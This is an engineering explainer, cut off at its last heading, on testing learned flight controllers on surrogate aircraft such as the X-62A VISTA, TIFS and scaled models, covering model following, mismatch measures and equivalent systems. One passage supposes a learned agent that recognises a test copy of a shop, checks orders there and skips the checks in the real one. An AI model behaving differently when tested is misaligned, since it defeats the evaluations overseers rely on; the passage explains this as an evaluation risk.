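# Testing a learned controller on a surrogate: what a result on a stand-in aircraft or environment shows about the real one

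## What a surrogate test platform is and what it is asked to prove

A surrogate test platform is a vehicle or environment that engineers test in place of the one they care about, after adjusting it to behave like that one. NASA began using aircraft this way in the late 1950s, according to Shafer's *In-Flight Simulation Studies at the NASA Dryden Flight Research Facility*. Engineers now also use the method to test software that learns to fly, robots, and programs that carry out tasks on websites. In each case, they use a result measured on the stand-in to draw a conclusion about the real vehicle or environment, and that conclusion can be wrong even if the measurement is correct.

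On May 26, 2023, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a two-seat F-16 with a model of the Fury, an uncrewed jet, in its computers. The Fury existed only as a digital model at the time. Aviation Week's *X-Plane Advances New Uncrewed Combat Aircraft Design* describes the flight, which lasted about an hour and a half. An operator on the ground could click a command such as a 90-degree turn, and the F-16 would turn as the Fury's designers at Blue Force Technologies had calculated the Fury would. Two pilots sat in the cockpit and could keep their hands off the controls.

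No learned software took part in that flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that such software had flown the same F-16 on 12 test flights five months earlier, but on those flights the aircraft responded as an F-16. Published accounts describe learned control and the imitation of another aircraft separately. The equipment was meant from the start to bring them together, and Matthew Niemiec, who led the laboratory's experiments with autonomous aircraft, spoke of combining the two capabilities. The relevant case here is therefore the combined one, in which a learned controller meant for the Fury flies an F-16 that responds like a Fury.

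In that case the Fury is the *target*, the system the controller will actually run on. The F-16, which the Air Force designates X-62A and also calls VISTA, is the *host aircraft*, the physical machine that imitates the target. An *in-flight simulator* is a host whose computers make it respond as a different aircraft would. The *surrogate* is the host together with the model it follows. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations, such as airspeed, bank angle and the position of another aircraft, into commands. *Mismatch* is any difference between how the surrogate and the target respond to the same commands.

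### Why engineers test on a stand-in

The simplest reason to use a surrogate is that the target may not exist yet. Blue Force Technologies had completed a critical design review of the Fury by 2023 but still lacked the money to build one. (An aircraft of that name now exists, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, which The Aviationist (2026) lists among the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft.) The same F-16 had done similar work in October 1998, when it imitated the X-38, an uncrewed test vehicle for a spacecraft meant to bring crews home from orbit. The USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* lists aims that include checking the aerodynamics and the control law before the vehicle's own flight, and collecting data to compare with that flight afterwards.

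Another reason to use a surrogate is that it can carry a safety pilot, who can switch the software off. Niemiec told AFRL that this would raise the rate of autonomy testing tenfold. An automatic system also disengages the imitation when the aircraft leaves a set of limits called the "safety sandbox", which lets engineers make larger changes between tests. Aviation Week notes that earlier trials of an autonomy program on uncrewed aircraft needed elaborate procedures to keep other traffic clear, whereas the crewed F-16 takes off like any other fighter and switches to software control once it reaches a test area.

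Saving time is another reason to use a surrogate. A new control system can take years to reach an aircraft, but the Test Pilot School's director of research said it takes a few months on VISTA, and that changes can be made overnight. The manager of the dogfighting program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said in DARPA (2023) that VISTA let the team skip a planned phase with small-scale aircraft and save a year or more. These estimates come from people who run the aircraft or pay for it, and the laboratory gives no count to support the tenfold figure.

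Shafer calls in-flight simulation harder, slower and frequently more expensive than ground simulation, and her centre kept it for the parts of a flight that nobody could evaluate adequately on the ground. A surrogate does save money compared with building the target aircraft and risking it. AFRL spent $15 million upgrading the F-16, about what it awarded for the design of the Fury alone, and the F-16 can later imitate other aircraft.

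### How a surrogate differs from other test platforms

In a computer simulation, a program calculates the behavior of both the vehicle and the air around it. Simulation is fast and safe, but it includes only the effects its programmers modeled. A surrogate aircraft flies through real turbulence with real actuators and wiring delays, although its response to commands still imitates that of the aircraft it stands in for.

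A ground simulator puts a pilot in a cockpit that stays on the ground. Shafer considers ground simulators suitable for much of a flight, such as cruise, but deficient for demanding tasks such as precision landings, because they reproduce the view and the motion poorly. A subscale model flies and has its own aerodynamics, and NASA still uses such aircraft to try out new concepts (Levine, 2026, *NASA Uses Subscale Aircraft to Accelerate Flight Innovation*). But a quarter-scale model with its weight scaled to match responds about twice as fast as the full-size aircraft, so a controller that suits one may not suit the other.

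A prototype is an early copy of the target itself, so it doesn't have to imitate another aircraft. It may differ from the production aircraft, but its designers' errors affect it as they would the production aircraft. An ordinary aircraft that carries new software is also easy to confuse with a surrogate. The Air Force has fitted several F-16s with an autonomy kit called VENOM, and DARPA (2026) announced flights of one under the control of an AI agent. Those jets always respond as F-16s, so they can be used to test a policy but not to find out how it would handle a Fury.

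Outside aviation, surrogates are defined differently because they may have no physical parts. A simulated robot or a copy of a shopping site becomes a surrogate when someone scores a finished controller on it and treats the score as evidence about the real robot or site. The same simulator is only a training tool while the controller is still learning in it.

### Feedback, delay and oscillation

A controller works by feedback. It compares what the vehicle is doing with what the vehicle should be doing, issues a correction, observes the effect and corrects again. The controller and vehicle together form a *closed loop*, which can behave in ways that are not obvious from studying each part alone.

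Engineers describe how the vehicle behaves in the control loop by its *frequency response*. Suppose a pilot moves the stick from side to side in a sine wave, A·sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second. An aircraft that responds roughly linearly will settle into rolling at the same frequency, following g·A·sin(ωt + φ). Here g is the *gain*, the size of the output relative to the input, and φ is the *phase*, which is negative when the output lags the input. A full cycle is 360 degrees of phase. Both gain and phase change with frequency, and most aircraft follow slow commands closely but respond weakly and late to fast ones.

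A pure time delay of τ seconds does not change the gain, but it adds a phase lag of 57.3·ω·τ degrees at a frequency of ω radians per second. A delay of 0.1 seconds therefore adds about 6 degrees of lag to a gentle correction at 1 radian per second, which takes about six seconds per cycle, and 57 degrees to a sharp one at 10 radians per second. Lag matters because a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the vehicle the way it is already going. If the gain around the loop is also large enough at that frequency, each correction adds to the error it should remove, and the oscillation continues or grows.

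When the controller is a person, the result is a *pilot-induced oscillation*, or PIO, an unwanted oscillation that the pilot's corrections sustain. Shafer recounts a case from the X-15 rocket plane, flown with its roll damper switched off. The pilot tried to hold the stick still, but the aircraft's motion moved the pilot's arm, which moved the stick and made the oscillation larger. Conventional corrections also made it larger, but it died out when the pilot let go. NASA had first studied the problem in a simulator that did not move, where the aircraft seemed easier to control than it was. Shafer observes that such simulators seldom produce PIOs, however badly the aircraft handles, which is a major reason to do the imitation in flight instead.

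### How pilots rate an aircraft and how a policy learns to fly one

Engineers learned most of what they know about surrogates from work with human pilots, and they recorded much of it on the scale in Cooper and Harper (1969), *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*. The pilot rates an aircraft in a specified task from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) by answering up to three questions. The first is whether the aircraft is controllable. If not, the rating is 10. The second is whether the pilot can achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload. If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. The third is whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6, and if so, it is 1, 2 or 3. Within each group, the pilot chooses the rating by how much he or she has to compensate for the aircraft's faults. A 5, for example, means that adequate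 performance requires considerable compensation.

Cooper and Harper argue that measuring how precisely an aircraft flew is not enough and that the pilot's opinion is also needed. A pilot is an adaptive controller, who can fly a poor aircraft almost as precisely as a good one by working harder. The measurement then hides a difference that would appear as soon as the pilot had other duties. A learned policy gives no report of workload, so a test of one has to rely on the kind of measurement that Cooper and Harper thought insufficient.

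The rating scale is ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step between them equals the step from 6 to 7, and the two engineers warn against arithmetic that assumes it does. A rating also doesn't determine what a customer should accept. One airline pilot in a landing study rated some aircraft 5 and 6, which still means usable on the scale, but later said his airline would refuse anything worse than 4½.

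*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) gives the standard account of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, usually a neural network, to increase the expected total reward. The researchers trained such a policy to inspect a spacecraft and then used it unmodified on real drones, a practice called zero-shot transfer.

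Training a controller takes far more attempts than a real aircraft could supply, so it happens in a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) is unusually explicit about the assumption this requires. It takes the best policy found for steering aircraft out of each other's way in a simplified environment, with its own dynamics and rules, and applies it to the real task "assuming the similarity of the transitions and conditions". It also describes the simplified task as the more conservative of the two, which is a reason to hope that the manoeuvres will be feasible. Training cannot check the assumption, and an official of one of the AFRL programs said that this is why policies trained in simulation are flown on the X-62A, to find out how live flight differs.

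### The inference in five premises

The test yields a score for the policy on the host, in the conditions of the test. The decision needs a score for the same policy on the target, in the conditions of use. Five premises connect them:

1. The model of the target is accurate.
2. The host reproduces that model.
3. The remaining mismatch does not matter to this controller on this task.
4. The tested conditions cover those of use.
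5. The controller does not act differently because it is on the surrogate.

All five have to be true. If each had a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 percent. If one is false, the policy may still do well on the target, but the test is no longer evidence that it will.

Shafer writes that a simulation is only as good as the understanding of the aircraft it simulates. If the Fury's designers had overestimated the effect of its ailerons by a third, for example, the F-16 would imitate a more agile jet than the real Fury, even if it followed the model perfectly. A policy could then pass every test on the F-16 and still turn the real Fury too slowly to avoid a collision. More flights on the surrogate would not reveal the error, because they would all use the same model. Data from the target aircraft would, which is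 why the X-38 team planned a comparison with later flights.

In 1960 NASA used a converted jet trainer, the NT-33A, to imitate the X-15 re-entering the atmosphere. The pilot was supposed to feel the acceleration build up gradually, and the trainer produced that feeling by rolling. This worked because the pilot flew under a hood, on instruments alone, and could not see the horizon tilt. If a policy that reads the true bank angle flew the same trainer, its score would be for a vehicle that rolls when it should not, even if the model of the X-15 were perfect and the acceleration matched. No host aircraft reproduces a model exactly. In practice, the premise that the host reproduces the model means that it does so to within a mismatch the engineers know about.

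How much of the remaining mismatch between surrogate and target is harmless depends on the controller. In a simple model, a vehicle's bank angle changes at whatever rate the controller commands, after a delay of τ seconds, and the controller commands a rate of k times the error. This loop is stable only if k·τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. If the delay is 0.05 seconds on the surrogate and 0.20 on the target, a controller with k = 2 is stable on both, because k·τ is 0.1 on the surrogate and 0.4 on the target. A controller with k = 10 is stable on the surrogate, where k·τ is 0.5, but the same 0.15-second difference in delay raises k·τ to 2.0 on the target, and the bank angle oscillates ever more widely.

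The official in charge of a successor program told Aerospace America that during DARPA's flights on the X-62A, the agents had "perfect" information and fought simulated opponents without live sensors. Success under those conditions is weak evidence that a policy would work with a noisy radar, even if the X-62A imitates the real aircraft exactly. That gap has since narrowed. In April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The safety equipment creates another gap, because the imitation disengages at the edge of the sandbox and the flights cannot show what the policy would do beyond it. If the real aircraft is uncrewed, it may have no pilot to take over there.

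The discussion so far depends on the controller using the same rule to issue commands on both vehicles. Test engineers have long had reason to doubt that people do this. NASA could run the experimental control laws for one of its research jets, an F-8, from a computer on the ground, and Shafer mentions as one advantage that the pilot did not know which configuration he was flying. A learned policy can also pick up cues that distinguish the surrogate from the real system. For example, a software agent that handles purchases might be tested in a copy of a shop where no parcel ever ships. If it has learned to recognise the copy, it may check every order there and skip the checks in the real shop. Its good score would then describe behaviour that occurs only in the copy, even if the copy matched the original in every response that matters to the task.

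## How one aircraft is made to fly like another

The second premise of a surrogate test is that the host reproduces the computed model of the target. A host has its own weight, wing and tail, so a computer has to move its control surfaces differently from the way the pilot or policy commands them. Engineers work out those movements using either response feedback or model following. In theory, both methods can give an exact match, but only under conditions that few real hosts meet.

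### Response feedback

Response feedback is the older method. Reynolds, Wasserman and colleagues (1972), in *Capability of the Total In-Flight Simulator (TIFS)*, explain it through the yaw damper, a device that measures how fast an aircraft's nose swings from side to side and moves the rudder to oppose the swing. An aircraft with a yaw damper behaves as if it had a larger tail fin. A response-feedback system does the same for the other motions and can weaken a natural tendency as well as strengthen it.

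Rolling is the simplest case. If p is the host's roll rate and δ its aileron angle, then roughly

dp/dt = a·p + b·δ

Here a is a negative number that expresses how strongly the air resists rolling, and b expresses how powerful the ailerons are. The target follows an equation of the same form with its own constants, where δₘ is the command from the pilot or policy:

dpₘ/dt = c·pₘ + d·δₘ

The computer measures the host's roll rate and sets the ailerons to δ = k₂·δₘ − k₁·p. Putting this into the host's equation gives

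dp/dt = (a − b·k₁)·p + b·k₂·δₘ

This is the target's equation if k₁ = (a − c)/b and k₂ = d/b.

Suppose a is −1 and b is 8 for the host, while c is −3 and d is 12 for the target. Then k₁ is 0.25 and k₂ is 1.5. For a command of 1 degree, the ailerons jump to 1.5 degrees and ease back to 0.5 as the roll rate builds up to 4 degrees per second. A steady half degree would have produced the same final rate but taken three times as long. The large early deflection makes the host respond faster, so the host needs strong and fast ailerons. Reynolds and colleagues give a related reason for choosing a fairly small host. Making a small aircraft respond more slowly is much easier than making a big one respond faster.

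The method's weakness is that k₁ and k₂ depend on a and b, which change with speed and altitude. If b were really 10 in the example, the host would settle at 4.3 degrees per second instead of 4 and would get there too soon. Engineers therefore have to measure the host accurately in each flight condition, then usually fly it again to check the settings.

### Model following

In model following, the computer takes the command, solves the target's equations as the flight goes on, and then drives the host to reproduce the computed motion. To find the aileron angle, it rearranges the host's equation and puts the target's motion into it:

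δ = (dpₘ/dt − a·pₘ)/b

Engineers call this *feedforward*, because it uses no measurement of what the host is doing. Let e be the error, p − pₘ. Substituting the feedforward command into the host's equation and subtracting the target's motion gives de/dt = a·e, so an error that starts at zero stays at zero.

Replacing dpₘ/dt with the target's equation turns the feedforward command into (d·δₘ − (a − c)·pₘ)/b. Response feedback gives the same expression with the measured p in place of the computed pₘ, so the two methods move the ailerons identically when the match is perfect. The methods differ in what an engineer has to change for a new target. The feedforward constants a and b depend only on the host, so the engineer changes only the model and can check it on the ground.

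Feedforward by itself doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the host. TIFS, a converted Air Force transport, therefore adds *error feedback*, an extra surface movement of −k·e. If the engineers' estimate of a is â, the error follows

de/dt = (a − b·k)·e + (a − â)·pₘ

In a steady roll, the error settles at (a − â)·pₘ/(b·k − a). If the true value a is −1 and the estimate â is −1.2, the host rolls 20 percent too fast without error feedback and 4 percent too fast when b·k is 4. A larger k would shrink the error further, but k can be raised only so far. Reynolds and colleagues raised their gains until the loop came close to instability or the surfaces moved so fast that the hydraulics might not keep up.

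### How many motions a host can match

A rigid aircraft can move in six independent ways. It can speed up or slow down, slide sideways, rise or sink, roll, pitch and yaw. A normal aircraft has four controls for these motions: elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle.

To treat all the motions at once, let x be a list of the host's speeds, angles and rotation rates, and u a list of its control positions. For small movements around steady flight, host and target follow

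dx/dt = F·x + G·u

dxₘ/dt = Fₘ·xₘ + Gₘ·uₘ

where F, G, Fₘ and Gₘ are tables of constants (matrices). For the host to move exactly as the target does, xₘ must satisfy the host's equation too. That requires

G·u = (Fₘ − F)·xₘ + Gₘ·uₘ

The right-hand side is the difference between what the target does and what the host would do with its controls at rest. The host's controls must produce that difference at every moment, which they can do for every motion and command only if each column of Fₘ − F and of Gₘ is a linear combination of the columns of G. The host must also start in the same state as the target.

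Some rows need no control. In level flight, for example, bank angle changes at the roll rate in any aircraft, so that row is the same for host and target. Six rows remain, three for forces and three for turning moments. With six independent controls, the computer can solve for exactly one setting of each. Three controls can produce only certain combinations of the six forces and moments, so no choice of gains will reproduce a target that needs other combinations. Reynolds and colleagues note that six controls are sufficient but not always necessary. A host with fewer can match a target if the two differ only in ways the host's controls can produce.

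A host with an elevator and nothing else shows what goes wrong. The elevator governs pitching, so the computer can choose its angle to make the pitch rate q equal the target's at every instant. The *angle of attack* α, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, then follows on its own. If the elevator's own small lift is ignored,

dα/dt = q − L·α

where L expresses how much lift the wing gains per degree, relative to the aircraft's weight and speed. When the aircraft pitches up at a steady rate from level flight at speed V, the upward acceleration at its centre of gravity is

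V·q·(1 − e^(−L·t))

The elevator angle does not appear in this formula, so there is nothing left to adjust. At 100 metres per second and a pitch rate of 2 degrees per second, every aircraft ends up with an extra 0.36 g. But after one second, a host with L = 1 has reached 0.22 g, while a target with L = 0.5 has reached 0.14 g.

The cockpit's position adds a second error. The cockpit sits ahead of the centre of gravity, so it also gets a jolt equal to its distance from that point times the pitch acceleration. The distance is 32 metres in the XB-70, a very large supersonic research aircraft, and 7 metres in NASA's JetStar, a converted business jet. If the pitch rate builds up over 0.2 seconds, the jolt is 0.57 g in the XB-70's cockpit and 0.12 g in the JetStar's, even though the two aircraft's pitch rates would match throughout.

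Szalai (1971), in *Motion Cue and Simulation Fidelity Aspects of the Validation*, describes the same problem in sideways motion, on real flights in which the JetStar imitated the XB-70. The JetStar used its three ordinary control surfaces, and the engineers chose to match *sideslip*, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side. Sideways acceleration in the cockpit comes partly from sideslip and partly from the changing yaw rate, whose effect is proportional to how far forward the cockpit is. These two parts oppose each other. The yaw part was larger in the long XB-70 at Mach 1.2, while the sideslip part was larger in the short JetStar. When both aircraft oscillated freely, the JetStar therefore pushed its pilot left when the XB-70 would have pushed its pilot right.

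Szalai's team then made the JetStar slip in the opposite direction from the model. That corrected the sideways push during the free oscillation, but the aircraft now yawed the wrong way, and the first sideways push after a sharp command was also wrong. Adjusting sideslip could not correct both yaw and sideways acceleration, because it changed them together.

Engineers have usually chosen which motion to give up based on what a person can feel. Reynolds and colleagues propose giving up angle of attack when host and target fly at different speeds, because a pilot normally cannot sense it. That would be a poor choice for a policy that reads angle of attack, and the NT-33A's rolling would be a poor choice for a policy that reads bank angle.

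The source of those inputs also matters. On TIFS, engineers could connect the cockpit instruments either to the aircraft's sensors or to the computed model. If a policy sends its commands to the model and also gets its observations from the model, those observations match the model perfectly, however badly the host follows it. The flight then shows little about how the policy handles the target that a ground simulation would not. The host's errors enter the control loop only when the observations come from the host's sensors.

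### Three host aircraft

The aircraft that engineers have used as hosts differ mainly in how many motions they control.

| Host | Original aircraft | Motions controlled independently | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-33A | T-33 jet trainer | 3 | Response feedback |
| TIFS | C-131 propeller transport | 6 | Model following, with response feedback as an option |
| VISTA in 2001, now the X-62A | Two-seat F-16 | 5 | Feedforward combined with response feedback |

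The NT-33A imitated other aircraft by moving its elevator, ailerons and rudder, so it could match their rotation but not the forces along each axis. According to Shafer, it also once had wingtip petals to vary its drag, but the operators removed them after a structural failure.

New surfaces gave TIFS its two missing controls. Flaps on the wings move up as well as down to change lift directly, and upright panels that pass through each wing push the aircraft sideways. The evaluation pilot sits in a separate cockpit on the nose. The engineers chose the C-131 because it was stiff and simple, so little of its own behavior would be noticeable. Reynolds and colleagues, whose laboratory built the system, write that the pilot "has no feel at all of flying a C-131", but at the time they had not flown a simulation above 200 knots or one in which TIFS and the aircraft it was imitating had different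 speeds.

*VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001) describes the F-16 as a simulator with five degrees of freedom. It cannot control sideways motion separately because it has no side-force panels like those on TIFS. Two added computers run the imitation and pass their commands through the F-16's own flight-control computer. Because the aircraft's safety does not depend on the added computers, engineers can change the software on them in less than an hour.

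Thurling and Landers also worked out how VISTA could imitate HiMAT, a small uncrewed research aircraft that NASA flew around 1980. HiMAT had canards, small wings near the nose, and the F-16 has none. The engineers used a pseudo-inverse of the table of VISTA's surface effects, which finds the nearest available combination of surface movements when no exact one exists. They left HiMAT's actuators out of the model and noted that VISTA's actuators affect the delay. Leaving out the target's actuators is acceptable if the host's are about as fast. A computer can add delay to imitate a slower actuator, but it has no general way to remove the host's own delay.

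The Air Force renamed the aircraft X-62A in 2021, during an upgrade that divided the work among three systems. An autonomy computer, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, runs the policy and gives the commands that a pilot otherwise would. A model-following algorithm calculates how the target aircraft would respond, and a new version of the simulation system makes the F-16 respond the same way. Any delay between computers adds to the F-16's own delay.

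Before VISTA's test flights, the customer supplies records of how the target aircraft should respond to step inputs and back-and-forth inputs of several sizes. The crew flies the same inputs in VISTA, and the engineers overlay the two sets of response curves. VISTA counts as a match when the customer and the operator agree that it is one. Thurling and Landers give no numerical threshold for that agreement.

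### Where the remaining mismatch comes from

Even with six controls, the match is exact only if the controls respond instantly and never run out of travel. On TIFS at 190 knots, a 0.1 g acceleration takes about 7 degrees of lift flap. If that acceleration oscillates smoothly at one cycle per second, the flap has to move at up to 44 degrees per second. At two cycles per second it would have to reach 88, but the flaps can move at only about 60 degrees per second, or 40 under full load.

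Such flaps could not reproduce the missing jolt in the elevator example either. Making up the 0.45 g difference between the JetStar's cockpit and the XB-70's would take about 31 degrees of flap deflection. Moving at its maximum rate, the flap needs half a second to deflect that far, but the jolt is over in 0.2 seconds.

Engines respond even more slowly. In flight tests, the speed of TIFS lagged the model's by about a second after a sudden throttle command. A policy that controls speed with short bursts of power would encounter that lag on TIFS whether or not the aircraft it was designed for had one.

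Sensor errors cause errors in the motion because the computer uses the sensor readings to correct it. Changes in thrust disturbed the air-pressure reading from which TIFS calculated its speed, and yawing seems to have distorted its angle-of-attack reading. Reynolds and colleagues could not explain why the aircraft rolled too strongly on one flight and much less so on a second with the same model and the same kind of rudder input. Sensor delay also forces engineers to reduce the gain or accept a less stable host.

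The equations also cause errors, because their constants are accurate only near one speed and altitude. TIFS needed extra terms to keep its flaps in the right position as the speed changed. To account for altitude, the team switched the system off and on again before an approach if the aircraft had been flying much higher.

The equations treat the aircraft as rigid, which sets another limit. Above 3 or 4 cycles per second, TIFS's wings and fuselage start to flex and its actuators' response starts to weaken. Reynolds and colleagues consider this tolerable because a pilot cannot control motions that fast, but a policy that issues commands dozens of times a second might command motions in that range.

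Turbulence affects the two methods differently. Response feedback changes how the host reacts to all disturbances, so a host that measures the airflow correctly reacts to a gust much as the target would. Model following treats the motion from a gust as an error and removes it. To reproduce the target's response to the gust, TIFS measures the gust with vanes, cancels its effect on the aircraft and feeds it to the model. In tests, this cancellation worked for vertical acceleration up to about 2 cycles per second, but it made sideways acceleration worse. With model following, the benefit of flying through real turbulence therefore depends on how well this processing works.

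Better equipment cannot remove a speed mismatch. If TIFS flies at 240 knots while imitating an aircraft at 480, and matches that aircraft's acceleration in a turn, its heading changes twice as fast as it should. The computer can match the heading instead by letting TIFS slip sideways through the air, but then the control surfaces soon reach the limits of their travel. For a target flying at 380 knots and TIFS at 190, Reynolds and colleagues calculate that a gentle 1.1 g pull-up could last about 10 seconds and a 1.1 g turn about five. They consider that enough for aerial refuelling, where the movements are small, but it would be too short for a dogfight.

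Host aircraft also fly to lower load limits while imitating another aircraft. TIFS stays within 75 percent of its allowable structural load because it manoeuvres more often than an ordinary transport. VISTA's limits with the system engaged were +6.8 and −2.44 g. Safety trips switch the imitation off at such limits, as the X-62A's sandbox does. On early turbulence flights, the gust signals commanded such fast flap movements that TIFS tripped soon after each start, until the engineers filtered the signal. Trips also bias the results because they cut short the most violent manoeuvres, so the record of an aggressive policy shows mostly its gentler flying.

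### The HL-10 and the JetStar

In two flights in 1967, NASA used the JetStar to imitate the pitching of the HL-10, a wingless research aircraft that got its lift from the shape of its body. Shafer reports that the simulation was "not entirely satisfactory" because of limits in the JetStar's closed-loop response, or how quickly it could follow the model with its error feedback running.

Szalai's figures from the XB-70 work show how such a limit arises. Without error feedback, the JetStar tended to pitch up and down at 2.6 radians per second. Error feedback raised this to 4.5, but the engineers could not raise it further. The sensor signal they needed for damping was noisy, which limited the gain they could apply to it. Without more damping, stronger error feedback would have made the aircraft oscillate.

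A simple loop with the JetStar's frequency and damping lags about 17 degrees behind a model oscillating at 1.5 radians per second, the XB-70's natural pitching frequency at Mach 2.35. At 4 radians per second, the lag is about 74 degrees. The team reduced the lag by also feeding in the rate of change of the model's angle of attack. They adjusted the settings while the model oscillated at its natural frequency, so the match is best near that frequency and poorer elsewhere.

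The HL-10 was far smaller than the XB-70 and probably responded faster, which would have put it closer to the JetStar's limit. Shafer's source for the verdict was an interview with Szalai, which is also the source for a statement that the JetStar followed its models extraordinarily well. Both can be true, because how faithfully a host aircraft imitates a target depends on the target. A good record with one target is therefore weak evidence for the next, especially if the next one responds faster.

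### Scaled models

A small flying model flies like its target because of its shape and weight, without using a computed model of the target. Mistakes in the engineers' equations for the target's wing therefore don't affect how the small model flies, but its size introduces other errors.

NASA's AirSTAR programme flies models of airliners at 5.5 percent of full size to study stalls and failures that would be too dangerous to try in a real one. In *Practical Application of a Subscale Transport Aircraft for Flight Research*, Cunningham, Foster and colleagues describe how the designers give the model the same *Froude number* as the airliner. This number, V²/(g·l), where V is speed, g is gravity and l is length, compares the accelerations of flight with gravity. Since gravity is the same for both, the model's speed has to shrink with the square root of its length. The square root of 0.055 is 0.235,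 so the model flies at just under a quarter of the airliner's speed, and its motions happen about 4.3 times faster.

If the designers also scale the weight and its distribution, the model flies a miniature version of the airliner's path and passes through the same angles. Its accelerations are the same as the airliner's, so a 1.5 g turn is 1.5 g for both.

The model responds about 4.3 times as fast as the airliner, so its controller and actuators must be faster by the same factor. A controller that updates 50 times a second on the airliner must update about 213 times a second on the model, and an actuator that moves at 60 degrees per second must move at 256. Delays also matter more by this factor. AirSTAR's control computer stays on the ground and exchanges data with the aircraft by radio. If that link took 0.05 seconds, the effect would be like a delay of 0.21 seconds on the airliner. A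 policy trained for the airliner would also need its inputs and outputs converted, because the model's roll and pitch rates are higher by this factor too.

Matching the Froude number leaves two other ratios unmatched. The Mach number, speed relative to the speed of sound, falls with the speed, so an airliner's cruise at Mach 0.8 becomes Mach 0.19. Cunningham and colleagues accept the aerodynamic results only below Mach 0.45. The Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of the air with its stickiness, depends on speed times length, so in the same air it drops to about a seventy-eighth of its full-size value. They warn that this can change the wing's lift in some conditions. Stall is generally among the most sensitive of these, and NASA built AirSTAR partly to study stalls.

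Before risking the expensive scaled aircraft, the NASA team flew a surrogate for it, an off-the-shelf jet model called the S-2, which had similar weight and size and identical instruments. These flights could expose faults in the software, the radio links and the crew's procedures. But nobody had scaled the S-2's weight distribution to an airliner's, so its handling was evidence only about the S-2.

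## How mismatch is measured and how much of it pilots notice

VISTA's operators and customers judge a match by laying one set of response curves over another. Other engineers have measured such differences numerically, mostly to find out whether a simple model of a complicated aircraft was close enough to predict how pilots would rate the aircraft. They developed two tools, a single score for the whole mismatch and a set of limits at each frequency. Both can also be used to compare a surrogate with its target, but the same mismatch can be acceptable by one and unacceptable by the other.

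### Mismatch as an added filter

Suppose the surrogate and the target receive the same sine-wave command. The mismatch at that frequency is the surrogate's gain divided by the target's, and the surrogate's phase minus the target's. Across frequencies, these values describe a filter called the *added dynamics*. If an engineer put this filter in series with the target, the two together would respond exactly as the surrogate does.

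Engineers express a filter's gain in decibels (dB), which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of output to input amplitude. An extra 1 dB means 12 percent more response, and an extra 6 dB means about twice as much. When two filters act in series, their gains in decibels add and so do their phases, so an engineer can total the effects of a computer, a sensor and an actuator.

The usual notation is a formula in s, which equals jω for a sine wave of frequency ω, where j is the square root of −1. The formula gives a complex number whose size is the gain and whose angle is the phase. A pure delay of τ seconds is e^(−τs), and a simple lag with time constant T, such as an actuator's gradual response to a command, is 1/(T·s + 1).

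These measures of mismatch assume that the aircraft's response is roughly proportional to the command. That assumption fails when a manoeuvre requires a flap to move faster than it can, so a surrogate can match its target in gentle manoeuvres but not in violent ones.

### Low-order equivalent systems

In older aircraft, a formula with a few constants described the response to the stick well enough, and the US military specification set limits on those constants. In the F-16, the YF-17, the F-18A and the Space Shuttle, the computers and filters of the electronic flight control systems added so many dynamics that these constants no longer described the response, according to Radford, Smith and Bailey (1980) in *Landing Flying Qualities Evaluation Criteria for Augmented Aircraft*. They write that every design with such a system had shown significant handling problems in its final evaluation,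 and they blame this largely on the lack of suitable criteria.

Engineers at McDonnell Aircraft proposed keeping the simple formula and adding a delay to it. For the pitch rate q that follows a stick movement δ, the formula is

q/δ = K·(s + 1/T)·e^(−τs) / (s² + 2·ζ·ω₀·s + ω₀²)

K sets the strength of the response, ω₀ is the frequency at which the nose tends to bob up and down, ζ describes how quickly the bobbing dies out, and T relates the pitching to the change in flight path. The delay τ, called the *equivalent time delay*, accounts for everything else. With its constants fitted to a particular aircraft, the formula is called that aircraft's *low-order equivalent system*.

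One number can stand for so many parts because most of them act like delays at the frequencies a pilot uses. An actuator with a lag of T = 0.05 seconds shifts the phase by 2.9 degrees at 1 radian per second, 8.5 degrees at 3 and 26.6 degrees at 10. A pure delay of 0.05 seconds shifts it by 2.9, 8.6 and 28.6 degrees. The actuator also weakens the response, but only by 1 dB at 10 radians per second.

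To fit the formula, engineers compare it with the real frequency response at n frequencies, usually between 0.1 and 10 radians per second and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They then adjust the constants to make the following cost as small as possible:

M = (20/n) · Σ [ (gain error in dB)² + 0.02 · (phase error in degrees)² ]

The customary weight of 0.02 makes a phase error of 7 degrees count as much as a gain error of 1 dB. Peahl, Kolkailah and Sandlin (1986), in *A Survey of Handling Qualities Criteria and Their Applications*, treat a fit as adequate when M is below 20. They add that if no simple formula fits an aircraft that well, the aircraft generally handles no better than Level 2. Level 1 corresponds to Cooper-Harper ratings up to 3.5, Level 2 to ratings from 3.5 to 6.5, and Level 3 to ratings from 6.5 to 9. However, they accepted a fit with an M of 27.2 for one fighter, whose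 flight data were noisy, because the curves looked fairly close.

A low mismatch doesn't guarantee that the fitted constants mean what they seem to. Peahl and colleagues call the sideways case basically a matter of trial and error, and their example, a computed model of an F-104 fighter, shows why. They first fitted the formula to the rolling response and got a natural frequency of 2.18 radians per second for the aircraft's side-to-side oscillation. With that value held fixed, the formula fitted the sideslip response badly, with a mismatch of 34.7. When they let the frequency vary, the mismatch fell to 9.7 and the frequency to 1.67. Fitting both responses together gave a frequency of 1.99 and a mismatch of 6.2. The same model therefore gave "equivalent" frequencies that differed by almost a quarter. An engineer who compares the fitted constants of a surrogate and its target may find differences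 that come from the fitting, or miss real ones.

The constants predict pilots' opinions only roughly. Peahl and colleagues applied equivalent systems and two rival methods to three aircraft. The three methods performed similarly, each predicting within one level of the pilots' ratings more than half the time.

### Limits on delay

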